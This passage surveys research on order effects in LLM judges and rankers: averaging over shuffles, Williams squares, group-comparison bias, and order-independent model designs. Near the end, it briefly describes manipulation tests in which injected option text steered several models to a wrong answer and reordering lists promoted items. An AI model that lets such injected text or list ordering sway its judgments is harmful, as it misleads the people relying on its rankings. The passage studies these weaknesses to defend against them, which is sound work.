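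Five shuffles gave about two-thirds of the improvement that twenty did. When Xu and colleagues varied the order of the scores in a rubric, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did, for judges that benefited at all. But agreement with human marks improved mainly for judges that strongly preferred certain positions.

Combining orders can help newer models too. In *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the most factually reliable of four answers to each of 300 questions. Combining seven orders raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 86.0% to 91.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 86.3% to 89.7%. It corrected 21 of GPT-5.4's choices and made 5 right ones wrong, compared with 17 and 7 for Claude, whose gain could still be due to chance.

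These figures slightly overstate the benefit of using seven orders, because the researchers averaged three full rounds of seven, or 21 runs per question. In a single round, GPT-5.4 reached 89.3% and Claude 88.0%. Running the original order seven times gave 86.0% and 86.7%, so the improvement came from changing the order rather than from the extra runs.

If each run had an independent 86% chance of being right, a majority vote of seven would be right 99% of the time. GPT-5.4 reached only 89.3%, so it must have made most of its mistakes in every order. Huang and colleagues warn that their runs share the same model, instructions and answers, which limits how much averaging can help.

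### Shuffled batches for long lists

Changing which candidates appear together, as well as their order, can help with long lists. Korikov and colleagues had GPT-4o score 90 legal passages for each search query and measured how close its top ten came to the ideal top ten, with 100% as a perfect result.

| How GPT-4o scored the 90 passages | Scored once | Average of 15 scores |
|---|---|---|
| One passage per prompt | 44.9% | 46.8% |
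| Three batches of 30, always the same | 43.6% | 47.1% |
| Three batches of 30, shuffled and divided again each time | 43.8% | 51.3% |
| All 90 in one prompt, shuffled each time | 29.0% | 45.1% |

The shuffled batches did best, even though scoring each passage separately eliminates order effects among candidates. They also needed only 45 prompts per query instead of 1,350. The researchers think that mixing the passages differently each time gives the model more varied comparisons, which makes the scores more useful to average.

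Averaging can't fix rankings that reflect little but position. GPT-4o produced such rankings when it had to rank the shuffled passages instead of scoring them, and they scored 9.4% with one shuffle. Using Tang and colleagues' method to combine the rankings from 15 shuffles raised this only to 13.2%, far below the 37.2% for the search engine's own order.

### Can two orders show whether more are needed?

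An employer might try to save money by running the evaluator on two orders of the candidate list and paying for more only if the results disagree. This works only if disagreement between two orders predicts disagreement between others. *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?* (Du, 2026) tested this with two small models that ranked lists of 20 recommendations, each presented in eight fixed orders.

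Du measured how much each list's top ten changed between two of the orders, and then among four others. In four combinations of model and dataset, the correlations between the two measurements ranged from −0.06 to 0.28, so a list that seemed stable in two orders was often unstable in the others.

When the set of four included the two original orders, the correlations rose to between 0.60 and 0.72, but some of that agreement was automatic because the same rankings were on both sides of the comparison. Checking a quick test against a larger one that contains it inflates the agreement in the same way.

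Disagreement between the first two orders weakly to moderately predicted how far averaging would move the ranking, but it did not reliably predict whether the ranking would improve. Du measured improvement by whether popular and less popular items got the share of top places that their relevance warranted. By that measure, averaging improved the ranking in one dataset and worsened it in the other.

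An employer making an important decision is safer fixing the number of orders in advance and using that number for every list.

### Williams squares

When only a few random orders are used, they can easily be unbalanced. In six random orders of six candidates, each candidate has about a one in three chance of never going first. The simplest solution is to rotate the list, so that each candidate appears in each position once. For four candidates, this gives the orders 1-2-3-4, 2-3-4-1, 3-4-1-2 and 4-1-2-3. But candidate 2 comes right after candidate 1 in three of these orders and goes first in the other. If candidate 1 is excellent and the model shows a contrast effect, it will rate candidate 2 too low in those three orders.

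A Williams square, which the statistician E. J. Williams published in 1949, also balances which candidate follows which. For four candidates, the orders are 1-2-4-3, 2-3-1-4, 3-4-2-1 and 4-1-3-2. The table shows where each candidate appears and whom it follows.

| Candidate | 1-2-4-3 | 2-3-1-4 | 3-4-2-1 | 4-1-3-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Third, after 3 | Fourth, after 2 | Second, after 4 |
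| 2 | Second, after 1 | First | Third, after 4 | Fourth, after 3 |
| 3 | Fourth, after 4 | Second, after 2 | First | Third, after 1 |
| 4 | Third, after 2 | Fourth, after 1 | Second, after 3 | First |

In a balanced set of orders, every candidate takes each place once and comes immediately after each of the others once. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* calls such a design balanced "with respect to first-order carryover effects". The term "carryover" comes from experiments in which each person receives several treatments in turn, and one treatment may still be having an effect when the next begins.

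Food researchers have the same problem when one sample affects how the next one tastes. *Designs to Balance the Effect of Order of Presentation* (MacFie, Bratchell and colleagues, 1989) explained how to use Williams's designs in consumer tests. These designs later became common in consumer research, according to *Cyclic presentation order designs for consumer research* (Hasted, Buck and Wakeling, 2001). A taste test can give each order to a different group of people, but a single AI judge can work through all the orders.

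For any even number of candidates, the first order zigzags between the two ends of the list. For six, it is 1-2-6-3-5-4. Adding 1 to every number gives the next order, with 6 becoming 1, so the second is 2-3-1-4-6-5. If the numbers are arranged in a circle, the first order moves forward by 1, 4, 3, 2 and then 5 places. Because these steps are all different, each candidate immediately follows every other candidate exactly once over the six orders.

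Ten candidates therefore need only ten orders. An odd number generally needs twice as many orders as candidates, so five candidates need ten. Adding a dummy sixth candidate would reduce this to six orders and still balance the positions and neighbours of the five real candidates.

### What balance adds

Williams squares for an even number of candidates also contain the reverse of each of their orders. In the square for four, 3-4-2-1 is the reverse of 1-2-4-3, and 4-1-3-2 is the reverse of 2-3-1-4. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, show that this removes a kind of order effect that rotation can't.

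Suppose a model favours A when B comes right after it and penalises A equally when C does, counting the first candidate in the list as coming right after the last. B follows A in the order A-B-C and in both its rotations, B-C-A and C-A-B, so averaging the three results leaves A's whole advantage in place. In the reverse orders, C follows A, so A is penalised in all three. Someone who tests a model only by rotating the list won't notice this effect either.

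To see how much such effects matter, Yuan and Yuan had five models judge 500 sets of four answers in all 24 orders. They then measured how much of the variation between orders remained after averaging only four. Four different random orders leave 21.7% on average. Rotation left between 6.0% and 10.8%, depending on the model, and a Williams square left between 3.3% and 7.7%.

Accuracy depended much more on using several orders than on which ones. With one order, Qwen3.8-27B picked the best answer 83.9% of the time. Rotation raised this to 86.8%, and the Williams square to 87.8%. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 49.1% to 61.9% with rotation and 62.0% with the square. In a separate test on six-option multiple-choice questions, the square was on average 0.69 percentage points more accurate than rotation, but this result did not meet the standard Yuan and Yuan had set in advance. Their square reliably brings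 the result closer to the one the model would give if every order were used, though that result may still be wrong.

Li and Ding compared Williams squares with random orders in simulations. The simulated judge accepted or rejected six candidates one by one, using formulas fitted to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One candidate was better than the other five, which were equally good. The table shows how often the best candidate had the highest acceptance rate.

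| Number of orders | Claude's formula, random | Claude's formula, Williams | Gemini's formula, random | Gemini's formula, Williams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 46.7% | 47.9% | 44.6% | 44.1% |
| 12 | 48.0% | 49.9% | 47.8% | 47.7% |
| 18 | 48.1% | 51.2% | 49.8% | 49.3% |

The percentages stay near 50% because the researchers made the best candidate's lead smaller as they added orders. The Williams square improved the result by 1.2, 2.0 and 3.1 percentage points with Claude's formula, although the first gain could be chance, and made no clear difference with Gemini's. Going first is a large advantage with Claude, so it matters that every candidate goes first equally often, whereas a candidate's place among the six has little effect with Gemini.

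The gain should be smaller in longer lists, where the unusual first place is only one of many. Li and Ding also got this gain with random orders by fitting their formula to the verdicts instead of just averaging them. With Claude's formula, the best candidate then won 49.6%, 51.3% and 50.9% of the time, which is about as good as the result from the Williams square, a method that needs no statistical fitting.

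### When averaging finds the best candidate

Li and Ding prove that, with enough orders, the best candidate will have the highest acceptance rate if its lead over the second best is large enough. The proof covers judges that react only to their previous verdict. It requires a minimum lead because no candidate follows itself, so even after many shuffles the best and second-best candidates have followed slightly different rivals.

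The required lead shrinks as the list gets longer. For a list of 30, the researchers' formula gives a lead of about 2 percentage points if the evaluator reacts to the previous verdict as Gemini does, and about 6 if it reacts as Claude does. Averaging may also work with smaller leads, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

### Comparing two groups

People also use AI judges to compare groups, for example to see which of two writing assistants produces better grant proposals. They usually shuffle all the proposals together many times and compare the two groups' average acceptance rates. Li and Ding show that this can give the wrong answer when quality varies more in one group than in the other.

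They measure a proposal's quality by its log-odds of acceptance. As the log-odds rise, the chance of acceptance follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50%. Suppose assistant A writes one poor proposal and one good one, while assistant B writes two equally mediocre ones. The table shows the results for a strict judge and for a lenient one that adds 2 to every proposal's log-odds.

| | Log-odds | Average log-odds | Chances of acceptance | Average acceptance |
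|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strict judge | −3 and 1 | −1 | 4.7% and 73.1% | 38.9% |
| B, strict judge | −1 and −1 | −1 | 26.9% and 26.9% | 26.9% |
| A, lenient judge | −1 and 3 | 1 | 26.9% and 95.3% | 61.1% |
| B, lenient judge | 1 and 1 | 1 | 73.1% and 73.1% | 73.1% |

The two assistants have the same average log-odds, but the strict judge accepts more of A's proposals. Starting from B's 26.9%, raising the log-odds by 2 adds 46 percentage points, while lowering them by 2 subtracts only 22. Above 50% the curve bends the other way, so the lenient judge accepts more of B's proposals.

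Leaving out some smaller terms, Li and Ding's result for many shuffles is:

**difference in average acceptance = slope × difference in average quality + ½ × curvature × (variance of quality in A − variance of quality in B)**

The slope and curvature are those of the S-shaped curve at the average quality of the two groups. If the groups are equally good on average, the first term is zero, but the second is zero only if their variances are also equal or the curve is straight at that point.

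Order doesn't affect the judge in the table, so better shuffling can't fix this problem. Collecting more verdicts makes it worse, because the random variation shrinks while the second term stays the same size. Eventually even a small false difference looks statistically significant.

In one simulation, Li and Ding compared two groups of 15 proposals with the same average quality but very different spreads. A test at the usual 5% level should find a difference in about 5% of such comparisons. The test based on average acceptance found a difference in 18.1% of comparisons with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150. Williams squares didn't help. With 150 batches, the more varied group had the higher acceptance rate 98.5% of the time with Williams squares and 98.1% with random orders.

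The researchers fit their formula to all the verdicts, estimate each proposal's log-odds, and average those instead. This kept the false positive rate between 3.8% and 5.5% with one test for a difference. With another test, which repeatedly resamples the batches, the rate was 18.2% for 30 batches and between 6.0% and 8.2% for larger numbers of batches. When the groups differed in quality and had equal spreads, averaging log-odds detected the difference about as often as averaging acceptance did.

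The formula also worked reasonably well when it was slightly wrong. In a simulation where the judge reacted to its last three verdicts, a version that included only the latest verdict produced 5.5% false positives with 150 batches, while average acceptance produced 70.5%.

### Average acceptance or average quality

Average acceptance may, however, be what someone wants to know. If a foundation will fund every proposal that the strict judge accepts, assistant A will win more grants. The groups' acceptance rates really did differ, and the 54.9% are false positives only because Li and Ding define a group's quality as its average log-odds.

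But the answer then applies only to a judge of that strictness. In the table, making the judge more lenient reverses the result, even though both assistants' proposals stay the same. Li and Ding's real judges also varied in strictness between batches. Average log-odds avoid this problem because a more lenient judge raises both groups by the same amount.

A disadvantage of log-odds is that they give great weight to extreme cases. Raising a proposal's chance of acceptance from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising another's from 24% to 76%. If the judge accepts a proposal every time, researchers can't tell from the verdicts how high its log-odds are. They have to add an assumption that keeps the estimate finite, and this assumption can affect which group comes out ahead.

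Li and Ding also tried both methods on real data. Two statistical programs had searched a collection of statistics papers for related terms, and each had found 15 pairs that the other missed. People had already concluded that the newer program's pairs were more meaningful. Three AI judges then assessed the 30 pairs in 160 shuffled batches.

| Judge | Average acceptance | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|
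| GPT-5.4-mini | Favours the newer program | Favours the newer program |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No clear difference | Favours the newer program |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Favours the older program | No clear difference |

The log-odds agree better with the human verdict, but this is only one comparison, and the human verdict comes from a paper Li co-wrote, which introduced the newer program. Gemini accepted 86% of the pairs and gave 60% of them the same verdict every time, so its verdicts gave little information about which program was better. With Claude, the newer program was clearly ahead in average log-odds but not in acceptance. Its lead therefore probably depends heavily on pairs that Claude almost always accepted or rejected, and the log-odds of those pairs are the hardest to estimate.

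The two methods led to the same conclusion for GPT-5.4-mini. When they disagree, an evaluator has to decide whether to measure how many proposals this judge would accept or how good the proposals are on average.

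## Evaluators built so that order cannot matter

Averaging over several orders reduces order effects, but each extra order requires another run. Researchers have also modified language models to remove information about which candidate comes first, so that one run gives the same scores whatever the order. This requires access to the model's internals, so an employer could do it with a model whose weights are available for download, but not with one offered only as an online service.

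### Tracing a prompt with three candidates

In an ordinary model, order can affect a candidate's score through the causal mask and position numbers. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens of instructions, then applications A (40 tokens), B (60 tokens) and C (50 tokens), then a closing question. The table shows each part's position numbers and the earlier parts its tokens can attend to.

| Part of the prompt | Positions, ordinary model | Can draw on | Positions, changed model | Can draw on |
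|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1–100 | Nothing earlier | 1–100 | Nothing earlier |
| A | 101–140 | Instructions | 101–140 | Instructions |
| B | 141–200 | Instructions, A | 101–160 | Instructions |
| C | 201–250 | Instructions, A, B | 101–150 | Instructions |
| Closing question | From 251 | Everything | From 161 | Everything |

In the changed model, every application starts at position 101, so each is equally far from the instructions. A new mask stops the tokens in each application from attending to the other applications. Each application is unchanged internally, so the model still has the order of its words.

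If the employer moves C to the front, A moves to positions 151–190 in the ordinary model, and its tokens can draw on C. In the changed model, A keeps positions 101–140, and the instructions are still the only other text its tokens can draw on. In the first layer, each token in A draws on the same numbers at the same distances as before, so it gets the same result. Those results are the inputs to the second layer, so its results are also the same, and so on through the last layer.

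The closing question draws on all three applications, but attention adds up weighted numbers, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The position numbers don't show which application came first either, so the answer must be the same whatever order the applications are in. In *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) proved this for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and named the method set-based prompting.

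Neither change is enough alone. *One Pass, Any Order*, by Bito and colleagues, tests both in InvariRank, an order-independent film ranker. Agreement between rankings of the same films presented in different orders (Kendall's tau) was 0.99 with both changes, 0.92 with only the new mask and 0.54 with only the shared positions. Shared positions alone therefore gave less consistent rankings than an ordinary model with the same training, which reached 0.89.

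An example in *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) suggests why the mask is needed. One list of facts describes Paris as great and London as awful, and another swaps the adjectives. If the two facts in a list share position numbers and all their tokens can attend to one another, the model can't determine which adjective belongs to which city. The mask keeps each adjective with its own city.

The agreement is probably 0.99 rather than 1 because of rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and these small errors build up over many layers. Egressy and Stühmer found no inconsistencies when they ran their model with 32-bit numbers, which are more precise than the 16-bit numbers they used in training but slower to compute with.

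### How a written ranking can bring order back

The proof assumes that each candidate's text stays the same when the order changes. Numbering the applications in the prompt breaks this assumption, because an application's number then depends on its position. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that numbering the options made their models more accurate, but it removed the guarantee that order cannot matter.

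Numbering the candidates causes another problem when the model writes out its ranking token by token. After "1" and "2", the most likely next token is often "3", whatever the third candidate is like. In *Set-Encoder* (Schlatt, Fröbe and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o was asked to rank 100 passages by writing their numbers in order, and it tended to leave them in their original positions.

Order effects also return if the model writes a verdict on each candidate in turn, as Li and Ding's judges did, because each verdict can affect the next. It is safer to take each candidate's score directly from the model's internal numbers. A written ranking can still be independent of order if it identifies candidates by name and the model always picks the most likely next token.

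### Keeping the candidates apart

Set-based prompting needs no training, and it takes slightly less computation than an ordinary prompt because the model doesn't compute attention between candidates. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions. For most models, accuracy stayed within the range that ordinary prompts produced when the answer options were reordered. Llama 3's accuracy was about as low as with the worst of the 24 orders.

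The method can do much worse on newer models. In *Prism-1*, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried it on Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B, which chose the right option only 48% and 51% of the time. With ordinary prompts and no extra training, the same models got 76% and 66% on a separate set of similar questions. They may have done badly with the method because their training never included several tokens with the same position number. Training on prompts that repeat position numbers this way helps, according to *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025).

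Egressy and Stühmer's Set-LLM includes such training. It also lets information from the candidates reach the instructions, which an ordinary mask prevents when the instructions come first. Candidate A can therefore affect the instructions in one layer and, through them, candidate B in the next. This influence doesn't depend on order, but it means the candidates are not completely separate.

On difficult science questions, the ordinary small model Gemma 2B was right 56% of the time on average, but it got only 27% of the questions right in every order. A majority vote over all the orders was right about 60% of the time, and Set-LLM was right 65% of the time in a single run. Across five models and four sets of questions, Set-LLM beat the ordinary model in 18 of 20 comparisons and the majority vote in 16.

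Teng and colleagues got the opposite result. Their version of Set-LLM was five to six percentage points less accurate than ordinary models with the same training. It did especially badly on a set of questions unlike those in training, whereas Egressy and Stühmer had found that Set-LLM usually did best on unfamiliar questions. Teng and colleagues had to write their own version because the original code wasn't public, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

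InvariRank scores each film separately, using the probability the model gives the film's text given only the instructions and the user's viewing history. Training does compare films, penalising the model when it scores a less suitable film above a more suitable one. With Llama-3.2-3B, ranking quality (how close the top ten came to the ideal, on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.82 for films, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary model with the same training. For books, it was 0.39 compared with 0.41.

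### Comparing candidates without an order

Keeping candidates apart prevents the model from comparing them while it processes their text. Other designs allow comparison but hide the order.

Schlatt and colleagues' Set-Encoder gives each candidate one extra token that summarizes it. When the model processes a candidate, it can use the other candidates' summaries but not their full text. All the summary tokens have the same position number, so they don't reveal the order. The Set-Encoder ranked 100 passages in 0.22 seconds, hardly longer than a similar model took to score them separately, while GPT-4o took 7.4 seconds to rank them all at once. The Set-Encoder ranked the passages about as well as GPT-4o, although it is a small model built only for ranking and can't write text.

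*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PINE, a method that needs no training and lets the model use the full text of all the other candidates when it processes each one. PINE treats the candidate being processed as if it came last and sorts the others by relevance to it, with the most relevant closest. If B is more relevant to A than C is, the model processes A using the order C, B, A. PINE measures relevance without position numbers, so the original order has no influence.

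When models judged which of two pieces of reasoning was better, PINE raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points. With PINE, Llama 3 70B did better than GPT-4o. But PINE takes extra time because the model has to sort the candidates again in every layer for each token of the answer. *RoToR* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) adds that the relevance scores are often so close that rounding makes them equal. The original order may then break the tie, in which case the guarantee that order cannot matter no longer holds.

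RoToR avoids this by using one fixed order, such as alphabetical order, and rotating it so that each candidate comes last in turn. The model uses the order BCA when it processes A, CAB for B, and ABC for C. For the answer, it always uses ABC. RoToR needs no training, is faster than PINE, and gave better results in Yoon and colleagues' tests.

| Design | What the mask blocks | How candidates can be compared | Extra training | Accuracy | Running cost |
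|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-based prompting | All text of other candidates | Only in the answer | No | Similar on older models, much lower on some newer ones | Slightly less than usual |
| Set-LLM | Direct links between candidates | Through the instructions and in the answer | Yes | Higher in the original tests, lower in a later one | One run with more precise numbers |
| InvariRank | All text of other candidates | Only by their final scores | Yes | Slightly lower | One run |
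| Set-Encoder | Everything except a summary token | Through the summaries | Yes | Similar to leading rankers | Slightly more than separate scoring |
| PINE | Nothing | Directly | No | Higher when judging reasoning | Extra sorting throughout the model |
| RoToR | Nothing | Directly | No | Higher than PINE | Less than PINE |

An employer can also sort the applications alphabetically before each run, which gives the same answer for every original order without changing the model. But the position effect remains, so if the model favours the first place, an applicant called Adams will benefit every time. Teng and colleagues found that sorting options from Z to A instead of A to Z changed 7% to 9% of a model's answers. RoToR may have a milder form of this problem, because its answers always draw on the candidates in the same alphabetical order.

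### Training that only reduces the effect

A model can also learn to rely less on order even though it still sees it. The simplest method is to shuffle the lists in the training data. Teng and colleagues found that this helped at first and then stopped helping. After three rounds of training, one shuffle still changed about 6% of answers.

Zhang and colleagues used a more demanding test. They took a film that the user had not gone on to rate, tried 50 random orders of the list, and checked whether any order put the film in the top five even though its average rank was lower. Someone who controls the order of a list could promote a product this way. The table shows how often it worked with 25 films.

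| Method | Ranking quality | Films promoted into the top five | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.829 | 12.0% | 1 run |
| Training on shuffled lists | 0.849 | 11.7% | 1 run |
| Training with a penalty for inconsistency | 0.777 | 0.7% | 1 run |
| Order-independent model like InvariRank | 0.784 | 0% | 1 run |
| One film per prompt | 0.763 | 0% | 25 short runs |
| Average over 20 orders | 0.848 | About 0% (estimated) | 20 runs |

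Shuffling the training lists improved the rankings but barely reduced the trick's effectiveness. The penalty, which applies during training whenever the model scores the same list differently in two orders, worked much better. For books, it cut successful promotions from 48% to 6.7% and lowered ranking quality less than the order-independent model did. Telling the model to ignore the order, in five different wordings, made no difference.

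Averaging over 20 orders gave almost the best ranking quality and nearly eliminated promotions. An employer with twelve applications can easily do 20 runs, but a website that ranks products for millions of visitors may not be able to.

In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave more weight in training to the cases that a biased model tends to get wrong. They shuffled lists of 20 passages and measured how often a ranker moved a passage from each starting place to each final rank. They then weighted the training examples by the inverse of these frequencies, which is called inverse-propensity weighting. Suppose the ranker puts the passage that starts first at the top in 10% of lists, but the passage that starts last at the top in only 2%. A passage that belongs at the top will then count five times as much in training when it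 starts last as when it starts first.

They also arranged the training lists so that each passage appeared in many positions. The table shows average ranking quality over ten collections of search queries, first with the passages in the search engine's order and then with them shuffled.

| Training | Search engine's order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Lists not shuffled | 50.2 | 40.3 |
| Lists shuffled at random | 51.6 | 49.8 |
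| Each passage in many places | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| Each passage in many places, plus weighting | 52.4 | 52.0 |

Most of the improvement came from varying the positions, and the weighting added little. The final model did slightly worse than its rivals when the relevant passage was among the first three, because it no longer favoured those positions. An equal average doesn't guarantee that each query gets the same ranking in both orders.

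### Independence from rivals

An order-independent evaluator can still reverse its ranking of two candidates when a third joins the list. For example, it could rank A above B when C is absent and B above A when C is present, regardless of the order in which the candidates are listed.

In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a stricter rule, now called Luce's choice axiom. It requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same whatever other options are available. Luce proved that a judge who has some chance of choosing any of the options can follow this rule only by giving each option a value that doesn't depend on the others and choosing in proportion to those values.

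Teng and colleagues built Prism-1 to follow Luce's rule and to be independent of order. Its mask and position numbers are like InvariRank's, but it has no closing question. The instructions ask whether the candidate that follows is the right answer, and the model's chances of "yes" and "no" at the end of each candidate's text give the score:

**score = ln(chance of "yes" / chance of "no")**

**share of candidate A = e^(A's score) / sum of e^(score) over all candidates**

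Suppose the chance of "yes" is 80% for A, 50% for B and 20% for C, and that another strong candidate, D, then applies.

| Candidate | Chance of "yes" | e^(score) | Share among A, B and C | Share after D applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 4 | 76% | 43% |
| B | 50% | 1 | 19% | 11% |
| C | 20% | 0.25 | 5% | 3% |
| D | 80% | 4 | – | 43% |

Adding D lowers the other candidates' shares, but A's share is still four times B's. Scores from InvariRank and pointwise evaluation also don't depend on the other candidates. Unlike pointwise evaluation, Prism-1 processes the instructions only once. For messages with 20 possible categories, it needed fewer tokens than an ordinary list.

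Order-independent models can be easy to manipulate if one option's text can affect another's score. Teng and colleagues added an option saying that a particular wrong option was the correct answer. This made set-based prompting choose that wrong option on 55% of questions with Gemma and 31% with Qwen, and made Set-LLM choose it on 23% and 15%. An applicant could use the same trick to raise a friend's ranking. The trick never worked on Prism-1, because one option's text can't affect another's score. But Prism-1's design doesn't stop applicants from writing text that raises their own scores.

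Whether a candidate's mark should be affected by its rivals depends on the task. A grant committee may want marks to fall when the field is stronger, as they did in the German interviews. An evaluator that compares candidates can still lower marks for this reason without being affected by their order.

### What comparison adds

Some questions can't be answered by judging each option alone. "None of the above" is right only if the other options are wrong. An employer hiring two people may want the second to have skills that the first lacks.

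Near-copies are also a problem. If A and B each have a 50% share and someone adds a copy of A, Luce's rule gives all three a third. B loses as much as A, although it would be more reasonable to leave B at 50% and split the rest between A and its copy.

Comparing options seems to add little for ordinary choices. On five sets of questions, Prism-1 was right 79.5% of the time with Gemma and 78.0% with Qwen. Ordinary models with the same training, which were given all the options in one list, got 80.4% and 77.9%. Shuffling the options once changed about 7% of the ordinary models' answers, and their scores fall to 77.8% and 74.3% if an answer counts only when it is right in both orders. Teng and colleagues also tried several ways of letting Prism-1 compare options, and none clearly improved its accuracy.

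Schlatt and colleagues found the same in search. A model that scored each passage separately did about as well as the Set-Encoder and GPT-4o. They point out that the people who created the tests also judged each passage's relevance separately, so comparing passages had little chance to help. When near-copies counted against a ranking, the Set-Encoder scored 0.82 and 0.80 on two tests, compared with 0.79 and 0.75 for the model that scored passages separately. The Set-Encoder had this advantage only after the researchers trained it to spot duplicates.

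Comparing candidates may matter more when each candidate's own text contains little information. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, keeping the candidates apart lowered ranking quality from 0.83 to 0.78 for films and from 0.62 to 0.51 for books. Korikov and colleagues also got better rankings of legal passages from shuffled batches than from scoring the passages one at a time. An employer could use separate scores to make a shortlist and then compare the finalists in several orders.

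### Consistent mistakes

An evaluator that gives every candidate the same score is order-independent but useless. Order-independence, like averaging, does not remove mistakes that a model makes in every order. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 16% of the films that users had not gone on to rate reached the top five in both the order-independent model and the one that scored each film separately. Some of these placements may have been unavoidable if a list had fewer than five suitable films.

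Greater consistency doesn't necessarily bring greater accuracy. Bito and colleagues had a model repeatedly choose the best film from a list, with the remaining films shuffled before each new choice. Agreement between orders rose from 0.64 to 0.83, but the share of lists with a suitable film in the top five rose only from 55.6% to 56.3%.

Order-independence can hide how close a decision is. If an ordinary evaluator picks A in one order and B in another, the employer learns that the decision is close. An order-independent evaluator picks A every time, so the employer should look at the scores as well as the winner. Prism-1's shares indicate its chance of being right about as well as an ordinary model's probabilities do.

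An evaluator that ignores order is still worth having, because it removes one source of error and stops anyone from using the order to favour a candidate. But employers have to test its accuracy separately, by comparing its choices with known results.

### Separate juries

Human judging has no real equivalent of these models, because a juror can't hear the second cellist without having heard the first. The nearest thing would be a separate jury for each contestant, which in Brussels would mean twelve juries for twelve finalists. A cellist with a strict jury could then lose to a worse one with a generous jury, and this difference between juries could easily be larger than the order effect they were meant to remove. An AI evaluator doesn't have this problem, because it applies the same parameters and instructions to every candidate.
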